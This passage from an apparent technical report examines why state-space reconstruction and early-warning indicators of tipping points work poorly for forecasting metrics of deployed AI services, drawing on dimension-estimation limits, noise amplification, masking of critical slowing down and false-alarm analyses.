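Response time is a much better candidate for reconstruction than a pass rate. An operator can read it every second, which gives 86,400 values a day, and queues and servers influence each other from one moment to the next. The forecast would be of the service's speed rather than the quality of its answers. The operator should still compare it with the last value and the plain average, which take almost no computation, because nearest-neighbour forecasts of the compiler's readings did worse than simple baselines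 even though the machine was fully deterministic.

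## Why many hidden dimensions defeat reconstruction

Nearest-neighbour forecasts did poorly on the compiler even though a computer follows fixed rules, so determinism alone is not enough. A general argument suggests that the metric of a deployed AI system will usually be harder still:

1. A forecast by analogy needs a past state close to the present one.
2. As the number of dimensions grows, the closest past state gets further away, and the number of readings needed to bring it close again grows exponentially.
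3. A deployed system supplies few readings before somebody changes it.
4. So the method fails unless the system moves in only a few dimensions.

The second step is arithmetic. Most of the dispute is about the "unless" in the fourth.

### How neighbours thin out

Suppose the state has $D$ hidden variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, and $N$ past states are spread evenly over the resulting cube. Each state then has $1/N$ of the volume to itself, which is a small cube with sides of length

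$$\varepsilon = N^{-1/D}.$$

That length is roughly the distance from one state to its nearest neighbour. By the same formula, a spacing of $\varepsilon$ requires $\varepsilon^{-D}$ readings.

| Dimensions | Spacing with 365 readings | Readings for a spacing of 0.1 | Time at one reading a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 10 | 10 days |
| 2 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 days |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1,000 | 2.7 years |
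| 5 | 0.31 | 100,000 | 274 years |
| 10 | 0.55 | 10 billion | 27 million years |

In ten dimensions, two states picked at random are about 1.3 apart on average. The best match in a year of readings is therefore nearly half as far away as a random day, and using what followed that match as a forecast is little better than using the plain average. Halving the spacing between readings takes four times as many readings in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

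Real systems do not fill the cube evenly, so the relevant $D$ is the effective dimension, which is the dimension of the set of states the system visits. Longer delay vectors do not raise it. For example, the chatbot's six-minute cycle has dimension one whether the vector holds two readings or ten.

Reading the metric more often helps less than it seems to. Isliker (1992), in *A scaling test for correlation dimensions*, found that estimating a dimension depends crucially on how many cycles the system completes, rather than on the number of points. If a cycle lasts six minutes, an operator who reads the response time every second collects 86,400 values a day but only 240 cycles. Most of the extra readings are taken a second or two apart within the same cycle, so they add no new example of what the system does when it returns to a similar state.

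### How many dimensions a series can reveal

An operator could try to measure the effective dimension before forecasting anything. The usual estimate is the correlation dimension, which comes from counting close pairs. If $C(r)$ is the share of all pairs of delay vectors that lie within a distance $r$ of each other, then for small $r$

$$C(r) \propto r^D.$$

Doubling $r$ multiplies the number of close pairs by 4 in two dimensions and by 32 in five. The operator plots $\log C$ against $\log r$ and measures the slope. *Distinguishing between low dimensional dynamics* (Provenzale, 1992) describes this slope as an estimate of how many degrees of freedom are active in a deterministic system, and stresses that the formula assumes a very large data set.

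Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, showed how few dimensions a short series can reveal. With $N$ vectors there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so $C$ can fall from 1 to no less than $2/N^2$, the value for a single close pair. If the operator measures the slope while $r$ shrinks by a factor of ten, the steepest slope the data can produce is about

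$$D_{\max} \approx 2\log_{10} N.$$

For 365 readings, that limit is 5.1. An estimate near 5 from a year of daily data is not evidence that the system has five dimensions, because a system with fifty dimensions, or a list of random numbers, could not produce a much higher estimate.

Forecasting is harder than this because a close pair helps only if it includes today's state. Every state therefore needs a neighbour, which takes $10^D$ readings at a spacing of 0.1. This halves the limit on $D$ to $\log_{10} N$, or 2.6 for a year of readings.

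*Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations* (Smith, 1988) gives a stricter estimate that accounts for two distortions. Vectors near the edge of the set have too few neighbours, which bends the line at large $r$, and gaps between vectors bend it at small $r$. Keeping the error within 5% then takes about $42^D$ points. *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations* (Hong and Hong, 1994) corrects both estimates and arrives at a minimum of $\sqrt{2}\,(\sqrt{27.5})^D$, which lies between them. The table gives the largest dimension that each rule allows.

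| Readings | Eckmann and Ruelle | Hong and Hong | Smith | A neighbour within 0.1 of every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 (average gap between "deepseek-chat" releases, read daily) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 365 (a year, read daily) | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 86,400 (a day, read every second) | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

The rules disagree partly because they set different limits. Eckmann and Ruelle's rule caps the value the estimate can reach, while Smith's gives the amount of data needed for an accurate estimate. Eckmann and Ruelle's cap also depends on a convention, that the slope is measured while $r$ shrinks by a factor of ten. An operator who measured it over a factor of only 3.2 would double the cap to about 10, but would have to fit a line to a very short stretch of the plot.

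Some researchers consider all such limits too strict. *Calculating the dimension of attractors from small data sets* (1986) reports that fairly small, noisy data sets were enough to tell periodic, chaotic and random signals apart, though this is a more modest aim than estimating the dimension. Garland and Bradley argue that Smith's estimate and similar ones are overly pessimistic for forecasting, and cite Sugihara and May's successful forecasts from series as short as 266 points with up to seven delays. But using seven delays does not mean the system has seven dimensions, and those forecasts may have worked because few dimensions mattered.

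Using too few data points can make a system look simpler than it is. In *Fractal dimension of spatially extended systems*, Torcini, Politi and colleagues (1991) studied chains of coupled chaotic units and found that earlier simulations had used too few points and so underestimated the rise in measured dimension as the embedding gets larger. An operator with a short series should expect the same error.

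### Noise is a separate problem

Even with unlimited past data and the exact rule that drives the system, the operator would still have to estimate today's hidden state from noisy readings to make a forecast. Small errors in the readings can become enormous errors in that estimate.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant keeps notes from earlier sessions, and its performance depends on three hidden variables, A, B and C. A might be the amount of outdated notes. Each day the pass rate falls by A/10, A grows by B/10, and B grows by C/10. The operator can recover all three by subtraction. Ten times one day's fall in the pass rate gives A. Multiplying the day-to-day change in that fall by 100 gives B, and subtracting once more and multiplying by 1,000 gives C. Each subtraction also combines the noise of more readings. Even keeping the noise in each reading to one percentage point would take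 nearly 2,500 independent tasks a day.

| Hidden variable | Readings needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 245 |
| C | 4 | 4,470 |

If B normally varies between 0 and 50, an error of 245 means that the operator knows nothing about it.

In a system this orderly, a longer history would bring the errors down. Chaos removes most of that remedy, since the error in an old reading grows as the rule carries it forward to the present. Take the simplest unstable system, with one variable whose errors grow by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ a day. A reading from $k$ days ago then carries only $e^{-2\lambda k}$ times as much information about today as today's own reading. With $\lambda = 0.5$, all past and present readings together are worth

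$$1 + e^{-1} + e^{-2} + \dots \approx 1.6$$

readings of today's state, however many years the operator has been collecting them. If the state never moved, a year of readings would be worth 365.

*State Space Reconstruction in the Presence of Noise* (Casdagli, Eubank and colleagues, 1991) treats the general case. It defines distortion as the uncertainty about the state that remains after a series of noisy measurements, and noise amplification as the forecast error that this uncertainty causes when the forecaster has a perfect model. When the dimension and the Lyapunov exponents are large enough, noise amplification explodes no matter how the forecaster reconstructs the state. The series is then a random process in practice, even though the system is deterministic.

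This result applies only when the system is both high-dimensional and highly unstable, so it does not rule out reconstruction from every noisy series. For a system that meets both conditions, an operator gains nothing from cleverer choices of delay, and it is sensible to model the leftover variation as noise. *Nonlinear time series analysis*, a set of lecture notes, explains that physicists who think of the world as deterministic often introduce noise to approximate effects that are too high-dimensional or too fast to model.

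### When different states give the same vector

Takens' theorem guarantees a faithful copy of the dynamics for a generic metric, but the operator's particular metric may be an exception. If two hidden states produce the same delay vector and then develop differently, no forecasting method that uses only that vector can determine which development will follow.

Suppose a certain run of readings precedes a pass rate of 56% in 70% of cases and 36% in the other 30%. The forecast with the smallest average error is 56%, which misses by $0.3 \times 20 = 6$ points on average. Forecasting the mean of 50% would miss by 8.4 points on average and would never be right. More data would let us estimate the 70% and 30% more precisely, but it would not reduce the 6-point average error.

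*Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Duan, Zhang and Guo, 2026) measures this remaining error with a score called intrinsic stochasticity. For a given reconstructed state, the algorithm finds the nearest past neighbours and where each one was $n$ steps later. It then finds the point with the smallest average distance to those destinations. The score is that smallest average distance, averaged over many states. A score of zero means each reconstructed state has a single future. The score grows with the share of cases that take the less likely branch and with the distance between the branches, as in the example.

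They tested it on the Rössler system, a standard three-variable model of chaos, with 5,000 samples, 50 neighbours and a horizon of 20 steps. They used rates of change instead of delays, which carry the same information as very closely spaced readings. They knew the true states, so they could also count false neighbours, those whose true state was more than 5% of the system's full extent away.

| What the observer records | Score | False neighbours |
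|---|---|---|
| Second variable and its first two rates of change | 0.05 | 2.4% |
| First variable and its first two rates of change | 0.11 | 3.7% |
| Second variable, its rate of change, and the third variable | 4.71 | 10% |
| Third variable and its first two rates of change | 14.37 | 8.9% |

The third variable stays near zero for long periods and then spikes. While it is flat, an observer can hardly tell when the next spike will come. Some operational metrics, such as a count of crashes or a refusal rate on harmless prompts, behave similarly and are poor candidates for reconstruction for the same reason.

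The nearly 300-fold range of scores overstates the difference, though. The score is a distance in the reconstructed coordinates, so a variable with large spikes can get a high score partly because its values are large. The share of false neighbours has no units and varies only about fourfold.

With limited data, a bad score can also come from a shortage of close neighbours rather than from lost information. The combination in the third row loses no information mathematically, since each reconstructed state matches exactly one true state. It scores badly because spikes are rare, so the 50 nearest neighbours of a state near a spike include some that are far away. Adding delays does not necessarily help. Duan and colleagues raised the number of delays from three to six in a related test on the same system, but this did not remove the loss.

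An operator could compute this score, because it does not require the true states. But 5,000 daily readings take almost fourteen years.

### Systems that settle into few dimensions

The best reply to the argument is that a system with many variables may move in only a few dimensions. The Lorenz-96 model, a simplified atmosphere, has one variable for each of $K$ places around a circle of latitude. Garland and Bradley used $K = 22$ and $K = 47$, with the same equations and forcing. The motion has a dimension of about 3 or less with 22 variables and about 19 with 47. The reply therefore holds only for the 22-variable version, and this is not obvious from the equations alone.

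A language model may have billions of weights, but its drift can have far fewer dimensions. Weights that stay fixed add nothing to the dimension of the motion, just as a pendulum's fixed length is not part of its state. Even when training changes billions of weights at once, behaviour may move along a single line. In Kaplan's experiment, changing one quantity, the share of harmful advice in the training data, shifted the answers steadily when reasoning was off.

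Reconstruction requires a low dimension, but the system must also evolve by a fixed rule, without outside intervention, and keep returning to earlier states. If a provider moves a model along a single line whenever it sees fit, past readings cannot predict the next move, even though the drift has only one dimension. An assistant retrained every night on its own recent conversations, using an unchanged procedure, could conceivably meet all these conditions. Its operator would have difficulty proving it, since a year of daily readings cannot distinguish five dimensions from fifty.

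### Forecasting with only two delays

Garland and Bradley also tried to forecast Lorenz-96 without a complete reconstruction. They used two delays, far fewer than the theorem requires, and compared the results with forecasts that used the number of delays suggested by the standard test for false neighbours. They trained both methods on about 45,000 readings. As before, an error of 1 means that a forecast is as accurate as repeating the last value.

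| Version | Choice of delay | Two delays | Fuller embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 variables | Usual rule | 0.391 | 0.441 (8 delays) |
| 22 variables | Best in hindsight | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| 47 variables | Usual rule | 0.985 | 1.007 (10 delays) |
| 47 variables | Best in hindsight | 0.115 | 0.325 |

The last row challenges the argument. Eckmann and Ruelle's rule calls for at least 3 billion points for a motion of dimension 19, and Garland and Bradley quote a traditional estimate of about $10^{17}$. Yet forecasting with two delays and 45,000 points cut the error by almost nine tenths.

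The success depends on how little happened between readings. The model advanced by only 1/64 of a time unit between them, and forecasts of both versions got worse as the delay got longer, so the best delays were very short. Two readings close together give the current value and its direction, which are enough to predict the next value of a smooth curve almost regardless of what the other 46 variables are doing. A straight line through the last two readings might have done as well, but the paper does not report that comparison. On a smooth wave with 55 readings per cycle, such a line would also score about 0.11. With the usual choice of delay, the two-delay forecast still had well under half the error of repeating the last value on the 22-variable version, but it was barely better on the 47-variable version.

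Using only two delays can also make longer forecasts less accurate. On the 22-variable version with the usual delay, forecasts of 50 readings had a relative error of 0.084 with two delays and 0.005 with eight. On the 47-variable version, the two methods were about equally accurate at that horizon.

So a short-term forecast does not require the whole hidden state, and step 4 of the argument is too strong if "fails" means that no forecast can succeed. The same approach can work on a deployed system only if the metric changes smoothly, with many readings per swing and very little noise, and the operator needs to forecast only the next few readings. Response time averaged over many requests might qualify, but a daily pass rate on 50 tasks does not, because two successive readings are almost no guide to whether the rate is rising or falling.

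### Outside influences and extra metrics

In 1999, Stark extended Takens' theorem to systems under an outside influence that follows its own deterministic rule, such as a weekly rhythm in traffic. The influence's dimension $k$ adds to the system's dimension $D$, so the observer needs $2(D+k)+1$ delays. In 2003, Stark, David Broomhead, Mike Davies and Jerry Huke extended the theorem to random influences. In that case, $2D+1$ delays are still enough for almost every sequence of influences, but each sequence has its own reconstruction.

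That last condition makes neighbours scarcer, because a past run of readings is comparable with the latest run only if similar influences acted during both. With three hidden variables, the operator needs seven readings, with six intervals between them. If each day's traffic is one of three equally likely kinds, there are $3^6 = 729$ possible sequences, so a matching one turns up about once in two years, and its readings must also be close to the latest ones. To forecast tomorrow's reading, the operator also has to know tomorrow's traffic. A customer who rents a model through an API cannot record some of the influences, such as the provider's changes to the model.

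Combining several metrics shortens the run of readings that has to match. Seven metrics read on the same day can, in principle, replace seven successive readings of one metric, so no outside influence can act between readings. Additional metrics can also reveal a hidden variable that the first metric does not respond to, and averaging related metrics reduces noise.

However, recording seven metrics a day for a year still gives only 365 past states, so the distances in the first table stay the same. A badly chosen metric can also make the reconstruction worse. In the Rössler tests, replacing one rate of change with the spiky third variable raised the share of false neighbours from 2.4% to 10%. Adding metrics works if they respond to different hidden variables, none of them is flat most of the time, and the effective dimension is about two or three.

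Running many copies of the assistant could supply more past states. In a year, 274 copies would supply the 100,000 readings needed for a spacing of 0.1 in five dimensions, provided they all follow the same rule but develop separately, each with its own users and stored notes. But an update to the underlying model would make all of their histories out of date at once.

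## Warning signs before an abrupt shift

Reconstructing a hidden state takes more readings than most operators will ever have. Early-warning methods need less, and operators can use them without knowing the rule that drives the system or how many hidden variables it has. These methods only check whether the system is taking longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, which happens before some abrupt shifts but not all.

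### A ball in a flattening valley

A tipping point is the threshold at which a stable state vanishes. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) compares the approach to a tipping point to a ball in a valley that slowly flattens. Small random kicks push the ball up one side or the other. While the valley is steep, the ball soon rolls back. As the valley flattens, each kick carries the ball further and the return takes longer, which is called critical slowing down. Eventually the bottom disappears and the ball rolls away into another valley.

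The simplest version needs one equation. Let $x_t$ be the ball's distance from the bottom on day $t$:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of today's distance that remains tomorrow. With $a = 0.5$, a disturbance of 10 points shrinks to 5 the next day and 2.5 the day after. With $a = 0.9$, it shrinks to 9 and then 8.1, and takes almost a week to halve. With $a = 1$, it doesn't shrink, so the ball no longer returns.

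The variance of $x$ follows in two lines. Each day's noise is independent of the ball's position, so the variances add. If $V$ is the variance of $x$ and $s^2$ the variance of the noise, then $V = a^2V + s^2$, and therefore

$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-a^2}.$$

As $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, $V$ rises from 1.33 to 5.26 times the noise variance, even though the kicks are no stronger. The autocorrelation at a lag of one day equals $a$, so it rises too. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) points out that these results are exact only for a linear system with one variable. They are a good approximation for a larger system if one slow direction dominates its motion.

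Autocorrelation doesn't always rise before an abrupt shift. If a system overcorrects, $a$ is negative and each deviation flips sign. For example, software might add too many machines after a slow minute and remove too many after a fast one. As $a$ approaches −1, the variance grows as before but the autocorrelation falls, so an operator who tests only for rising autocorrelation would miss the warning.

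### The usual procedure

The operator chooses a window, such as the first 250 of 500 readings, fits a smooth curve to it, and subtracts the curve. This step, called detrending, keeps a slow drift in the average from looking like autocorrelation, but a curve that is too flexible also removes the slow swings the method is meant to detect. Clarke and colleagues use a cubic polynomial. The operator then computes the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of what is left, moves the window forward by one reading, and repeats.

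This gives two new series, and the operator tests each for a rising trend. The common measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It is 1 for a series that always rises and averages 0 for one without a trend. But neighbouring windows of 250 readings share 249 of them, so both series change smoothly and often show a long rise by chance. Clarke and colleagues therefore compare each observed trend with the trends in 1,000 surrogates of the same series.

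A real rise in variance doesn't always mean a loss of stability. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, simulated a system in which the noise grew steadily and no tipping point existed. Its tau averaged 0.87, higher than in any of the seven simulated set-ups that were approaching a tipping point. An operator could accidentally produce the same pattern by calculating a pass rate from 50 conversations a day at first and 25 later, which would double its sampling variance.

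An update can also trigger a warning after the shift has already happened. Suppose it lowers a pass rate by 10 points halfway through a window, and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 7. Unless detrending removes the step, the variance in that window rises from 49 to 74 and the autocorrelation from zero to about 0.3. The risk of such late warnings is another reason to run a change detector first.

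Variance and autocorrelation also give useful warning only if the pressure on the system builds slowly. Clarke and colleagues simulated 5,000 approaches to a tipping point and 5,000 runs in which nothing changed, for many ratios of the system's own timescale to that of the outside pressure. Even with the best window length, the two measures separated the groups only when the ratio was below about 0.1. A poor choice of window could lower that limit to less than 0.01. If a service takes a week to settle after a disturbance, the pressure has to build over at least ten weeks, and possibly two years.

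An operator may also want to know when the shift will happen. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that converts the autocorrelation $a$ into a return rate, $\alpha = -\ln a$ per day. Near the most common kind of tipping point, $\alpha^2$ falls linearly with time, so the operator can estimate the date by extending the line to zero.

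If $a$ was 0.5 a hundred days ago and is 0.7 now, $\alpha^2$ has fallen from 0.48 to 0.13, and a straight line through those two values reaches zero in 36 days. But an estimate of 0.7 from 30 readings has a standard error of about 0.13. A true value of 0.83 would put the shift 8 days away, and 0.57 would put it about 190 days away. Ashwin and colleagues warn that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that the trend will continue to the tipping point.

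### Four causes of an abrupt shift

*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of abrupt shifts: a loss of stability, a random jump, and outside conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. Critical slowing down is associated only with the first. For deployed AI systems, this report adds a fourth cause, a sudden change that someone makes from outside the system. The examples in the table are invented.

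| Cause | What happens to the ball | Example | Do variance and autocorrelation give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost stability | The valley flattens until it has no bottom | Programs resend requests to a slow service, which slows it further | Yes, if the change is slow and the metric responds to it |
| Random jump | The valley keeps its shape and an unusually large kick throws the ball out | A chance run of bad notes sends an assistant with memory into a bad habit | No |
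| Fast forcing | The valley moves sideways faster than the ball can follow | Traffic grows faster than the operator can add machines | Not reliably |
| Outside step | Somebody picks up the ball and puts it in another valley | The provider replaces the model overnight | No |

The linear equation shows how fast forcing works. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and the valley's bottom moves 1 point a day. The ball falls behind until it recovers as much distance each day as the bottom moves, at a lag of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ points. At 5 points a day, the lag is 10. If the rim of the valley is 8 points from the bottom, the ball escapes at any speed above 4 points a day. Neither indicator changes, because $a$ is 0.5 at every speed.

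A small difference in how fast a parameter changes can determine whether a system tips. In a simple climate model that Fang and colleagues use as an illustration, the temperature tips once a parameter changes at a rate above about 0.175. Their two examples use rates on either side of that threshold, 0.16 and 0.18.

A software rollout is normally an abrupt change imposed from outside the system. The old system recovers from small disturbances as quickly as ever until its last day, so neither its recovery speed nor its metric readings can be used to predict the update.

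A frozen model tested on a fixed prompt set does not change over time, so it has no recovery that could slow down. The method makes more sense for the service that runs the model. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the time to recover from a burst of requests grows about 33-fold as the servers go from 50% to 90% busy. If users and programs resend requests that take too long, a busy service can abruptly reach a state in which it never catches up. Response time is the natural metric for detecting this risk, as it was for reconstruction.

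An abrupt shift is harder to time when a shift in another system triggers it. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow "upstream" system that tips and pushes a faster "downstream" one over its own threshold. Warnings about the downstream system typically came only on the timescale of the upstream shift, however long the upstream system had been under pressure. If a popular chatbot fails and its users move to a rival within a week, the rival's operator can expect a few days' notice at best.

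### When the metric mixes stable and unstable parts

The textbook theory assumes that the metric measures the direction in which the system is losing stability. But a pass rate or an average distance between text embeddings combines many things, most of which may be stable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, calculate how much this mixing delays the warning.

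They call the unstable direction $X$. It follows the standard equation for a valley that flattens and disappears,

$$dX = -(X^2 + \lambda)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $dW$ stands for the random kicks and $\sigma$ for their strength. The control parameter $\lambda$ starts below zero and rises, and the tipping point is at $\lambda = 0$, so $|\lambda|$ is the distance left. The ball rests where $X^2 + \lambda = 0$, which is at $X = \sqrt{|\lambda|}$. The pull back towards that point is the slope of $X^2 + \lambda$ there, $2\sqrt{|\lambda|}$ per unit of displacement. For small kicks, the variance is the squared noise strength divided by twice the pull:

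$$\text{Var}(X) = \frac{\sigma^2}{4\sqrt{|\lambda|}}.$$

Everything else that affects the metric goes into a stable direction $Y$, with noise strength $\tau$ and a constant pull $\beta$. Its variance is $\tau^2/2\beta$, whatever happens to $\lambda$. The metric $Z$ lies at an angle $\theta$ to the unstable direction, so $Z = X\cos\theta + Y\sin\theta$. Since $X$ and $Y$ are independent, their variances add:

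$$\text{Var}(Z) = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{4\sqrt{|\lambda|}} + \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{2\beta},$$

with $\sigma_X = \sigma\cos\theta$ and $\sigma_Y = \tau\sin\theta$. The first term grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so in theory the warning always comes eventually, unless the metric is exactly perpendicular to the unstable direction. The second term is constant and can hide the first for most of the approach.

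Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen illustrate the delay with an alarm that goes off when the variance is 50% above its value at $\lambda = -0.5$. Setting $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_X = 1$ in their formula gives these results:

| Masking noise $\sigma_Y$ | Variance at the start | Alarm level | $\lambda$ at the alarm | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.530 | −0.222 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.854 | 1.280 | −0.103 | 21% |
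| 10 | 50.4 | 75.5 | −0.0001 | 0.02% |

In the second row, for example, the stable part contributes a constant 0.5 to the alarm level. The unstable part must contribute the other 0.780, so $1/(4\sqrt{|\lambda|}) = 0.780$ and $|\lambda| = 0.103$, which is 21% of 0.5.

If $\lambda$ rises at a constant rate and the tipping point is 100 days away, the alarm comes 44 days before the tipping point in the first case, 21 days before in the second and 28 minutes before in the third. Even 28 minutes is optimistic, because the valley is almost flat so close to the threshold and a random kick would probably have thrown the ball out before the alarm.

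A tenfold difference in noise can arise in an ordinary system. If both directions are equally noisy, it arises when the metric lies at 84 degrees to the unstable direction, because only a tenth of any movement in that direction then shows up in the metric. In a space with many dimensions, a metric chosen for other reasons could easily lie at such an angle.

The masking also makes the observer overconfident about how much time is left. Someone who believes that the metric measures $X$ will invert the variance formula and conclude that the remaining distance is

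$$\left(\frac{\text{variance at the start}}{\text{variance now}}\right)^2$$

of the original. At the alarm this is $(1/1.5)^2$, or 44%, in all three rows. In the second row the true figure is less than half of that, and in the third the system is about to tip. The error always has the same sign, because the constant term makes the relative rise in variance look smaller than it is.

Sampling noise has a similar effect. Suppose kicks of 2 points a day disturb a coding assistant's true pass rate, and $a$ starts at 0.5. The variance of the true rate is 50% higher by the time $a$ reaches 0.71. With 50 tasks a day, sampling adds a constant variance of about 49 to the measured rate, so the measured variance doesn't rise by 50% until $a$ reaches 0.94. Running more tasks reduces this masking, but not the masking caused by a stable direction in the system itself.

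Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also examine how inertia and correlated noise affect the signal. A system with inertia shows critical slowing down in its position, but the variance of its speed stays constant right up to the tipping point, so a metric that records a rate of change may give no warning. When noise is correlated from one moment to the next, the variance rises more steeply, but the operator needs longer windows to measure it, and the signal may be harder to detect. They conclude that the absence of a warning is not evidence that a system is far from a tipping point.

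### Newer indicators

Masuda's method, TIPMOC, addresses the weakness of the simple trend test. As a system approaches a loss of stability, its variance should rise faster and faster, along a curve of the form

$$V(u) = a\,(u_c - u)^{-\gamma} + b,$$

where $u$ is the slowly changing condition, $u_c$ the tipping point, and $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are numbers to fit. The method fits both this curve and a straight line each time a new variance arrives. It raises an alarm when the curve has won by a wide margin three times in a row, after a penalty for its extra parameters. The fitted $u_c$ is the forecast of where the system will tip.

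Masuda ran each simulated system 100 times. The table's last column gives the share of detected runs in which the forecast was off by at most a tenth of the distance from the starting point to the tipping point.

| Simulated system | Runs with an alarm | Forecast close to the true point |
|---|---|---|
| Ball with two valleys | 100% | 70% |
| The same, with uneven steps and correlated noise | 99% | 32% |
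| Over-harvested population | 99% | 91% |
| Consumer and its resource | 100% | 21% |
| Network of 100 species | 99% | 55% |
| Steadily growing noise, no tipping point | 0% | – |
| Over-harvested population, no tipping point | 0% | – |

The method is therefore much better at predicting that a tipping point is coming than at locating it. It gave no false alarms in 100 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to 3%. Because the method compares a curve with a straight line, a false alarm is most likely when the variance accelerates for a harmless reason, which did not happen in either of the last two systems.

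The constant $b$ can in principle absorb a stable direction like Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's $Y$, but it would help little in their worst case. Masuda estimates each variance from 100 readings, so a variance of 50 has a standard error of about 7, which is twenty times the initial contribution of the unstable direction. The method also needs a lot of data. Fifty variances from 100 readings each require 5,000 readings, which would take three and a half days to collect for response times logged once a minute, but almost 14 years for a daily pass rate. Masuda did not test the method on real series and notes that experimental evidence for such a divergence is still limited.

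Nathaniel and colleagues use a different indicator, the prediction error of a Koopman model. This kind of model replaces one complicated rule for the state with a linear rule for many quantities computed from the state, such as the last 20 readings. The researchers fit the linear rule within a window, keep its main components and measure how badly those components predict the next values. The error grows near a loss of stability, partly because disturbances last longer and partly because a few components no longer describe the motion well.

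The model can handle fast forcing if it takes the outside influence as a second input. Its error then also tends to grow when the system stops keeping up with its moving stable state. In simulations with matched tipping and non-tipping runs, the Koopman indicators generally separated the two groups better than variance or autocorrelation. The version with the extra input performed best under fast forcing, where variance and autocorrelation often rose whether or not the system tipped.

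They also analysed ten runs of a NASA climate model. The Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation weakened sharply in two of them, and the error rose earlier and further in those runs than in the others, though two is a very small sample.

The tests also include five real series, one of which is the frequency of the power grid before a 1996 blackout in the western United States. That series has 11,301 readings taken in less than ten minutes, and a metric recorded once a day would need 31 years to produce as many. All five series ended in a shift, so they can't show how often the indicator would raise a false alarm. Nathaniel and colleagues acknowledge that when external conditions change quickly, a rising error is hard to interpret without comparison runs that don't end in a shift, which are rarely available for real systems.

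A third approach uses a neural network to learn which indicators matter. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained one on simulated series from many randomly generated systems, some approaching a tipping point and some not. The network estimates how likely a tipping point is and which mathematical type it would be. They reported that, on 268 model and real series not used in training, the network was far more sensitive than variance and autocorrelation and produced fewer false alarms. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) extends the approach to predicting when the shift will occur.

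A later paper by Fabian Dablander and Bury himself, subtitled "preprocessing matters", was less favourable. It warned that the results depend on steps such as detrending. Networks of this kind also learn to recognise tipping points from systems of smooth equations, and a pass rate with sampling noise, weekly cycles and occasional silent updates differs from anything in that training data. Masuda notes that the newer methods have rarely been compared directly, so nobody can yet rank them by error rate.

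### False alarms and the defenders' replies

Much of the evidence for early warnings comes from looking back at systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why this misleads. They simulated systems that were not losing stability and selected the runs that had collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before those collapses too. A ball that escapes the valley by chance has to climb the whole slope first, so its last stretch is one long excursion away from the bottom, which raises both indicators.

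The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. The same mistake in forecasting is to confuse how often a warning precedes a loss of stability with how often a loss of stability follows a warning. Suppose one quarter in 100 leads up to a loss of stability, and a rising trend appears before 80% of these losses and in 10% of the other quarters. Of 1,000 quarters, 10 lead up to a loss and 8 of those produce an alarm, while the other 990 produce 99 false alarms. Only 8 of the 107 alarms, or about 7%, are real.

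In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings propose fitting two models to the data, one stable and one losing stability, and simulating both to see how often a test would misclassify them. An operator can then estimate the false-alarm rate before the first alarm. *Early warning signals* (2013) adds that abrupt shifts and slowing down can occur without each other, and that the same sign can indicate danger in one system and safety in another.

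Early warning indicators have often performed poorly on field data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested old and new indicators on plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few shifts that fitted the theory of lost stability. Most indicators did no better than chance, and a recent machine-learning model performed poorly. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no warning signs in either bird population. It also points out that a manager has only one series and doesn't know how it will end, whereas researchers who test the method on simulations know which runs collapsed. The operator of a deployed model would face the same problem as the manager.

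Defenders can point to an experiment that avoids the selection problem. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes how Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web changed. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the threshold approached. The researchers had chosen the lake before anything happened, so the result can't come from picking collapses afterwards. But they studied only one lake, and they knew that a shift was likely and what would cause it. The review also cites sediment showing that another lake flickered between clear and turbid water years before it became permanently turbid. That evidence is weaker, since the lake drew interest because it had changed.

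Other defenders accept the criticism and try to state when a warning can be trusted. Ashwin and colleagues require pressure that builds slowly, small noise, a reliable estimate of stability, and a trend that will last long enough to extrapolate. They also fix a time horizon in advance and count false alarms and missed shifts within it, because a warning with no deadline can never be proved wrong. For a daily metric on a system updated every two months, slow pressure and a reliable stability estimate are already hard to get together, because a slow change needs a long record and each update restarts the record.

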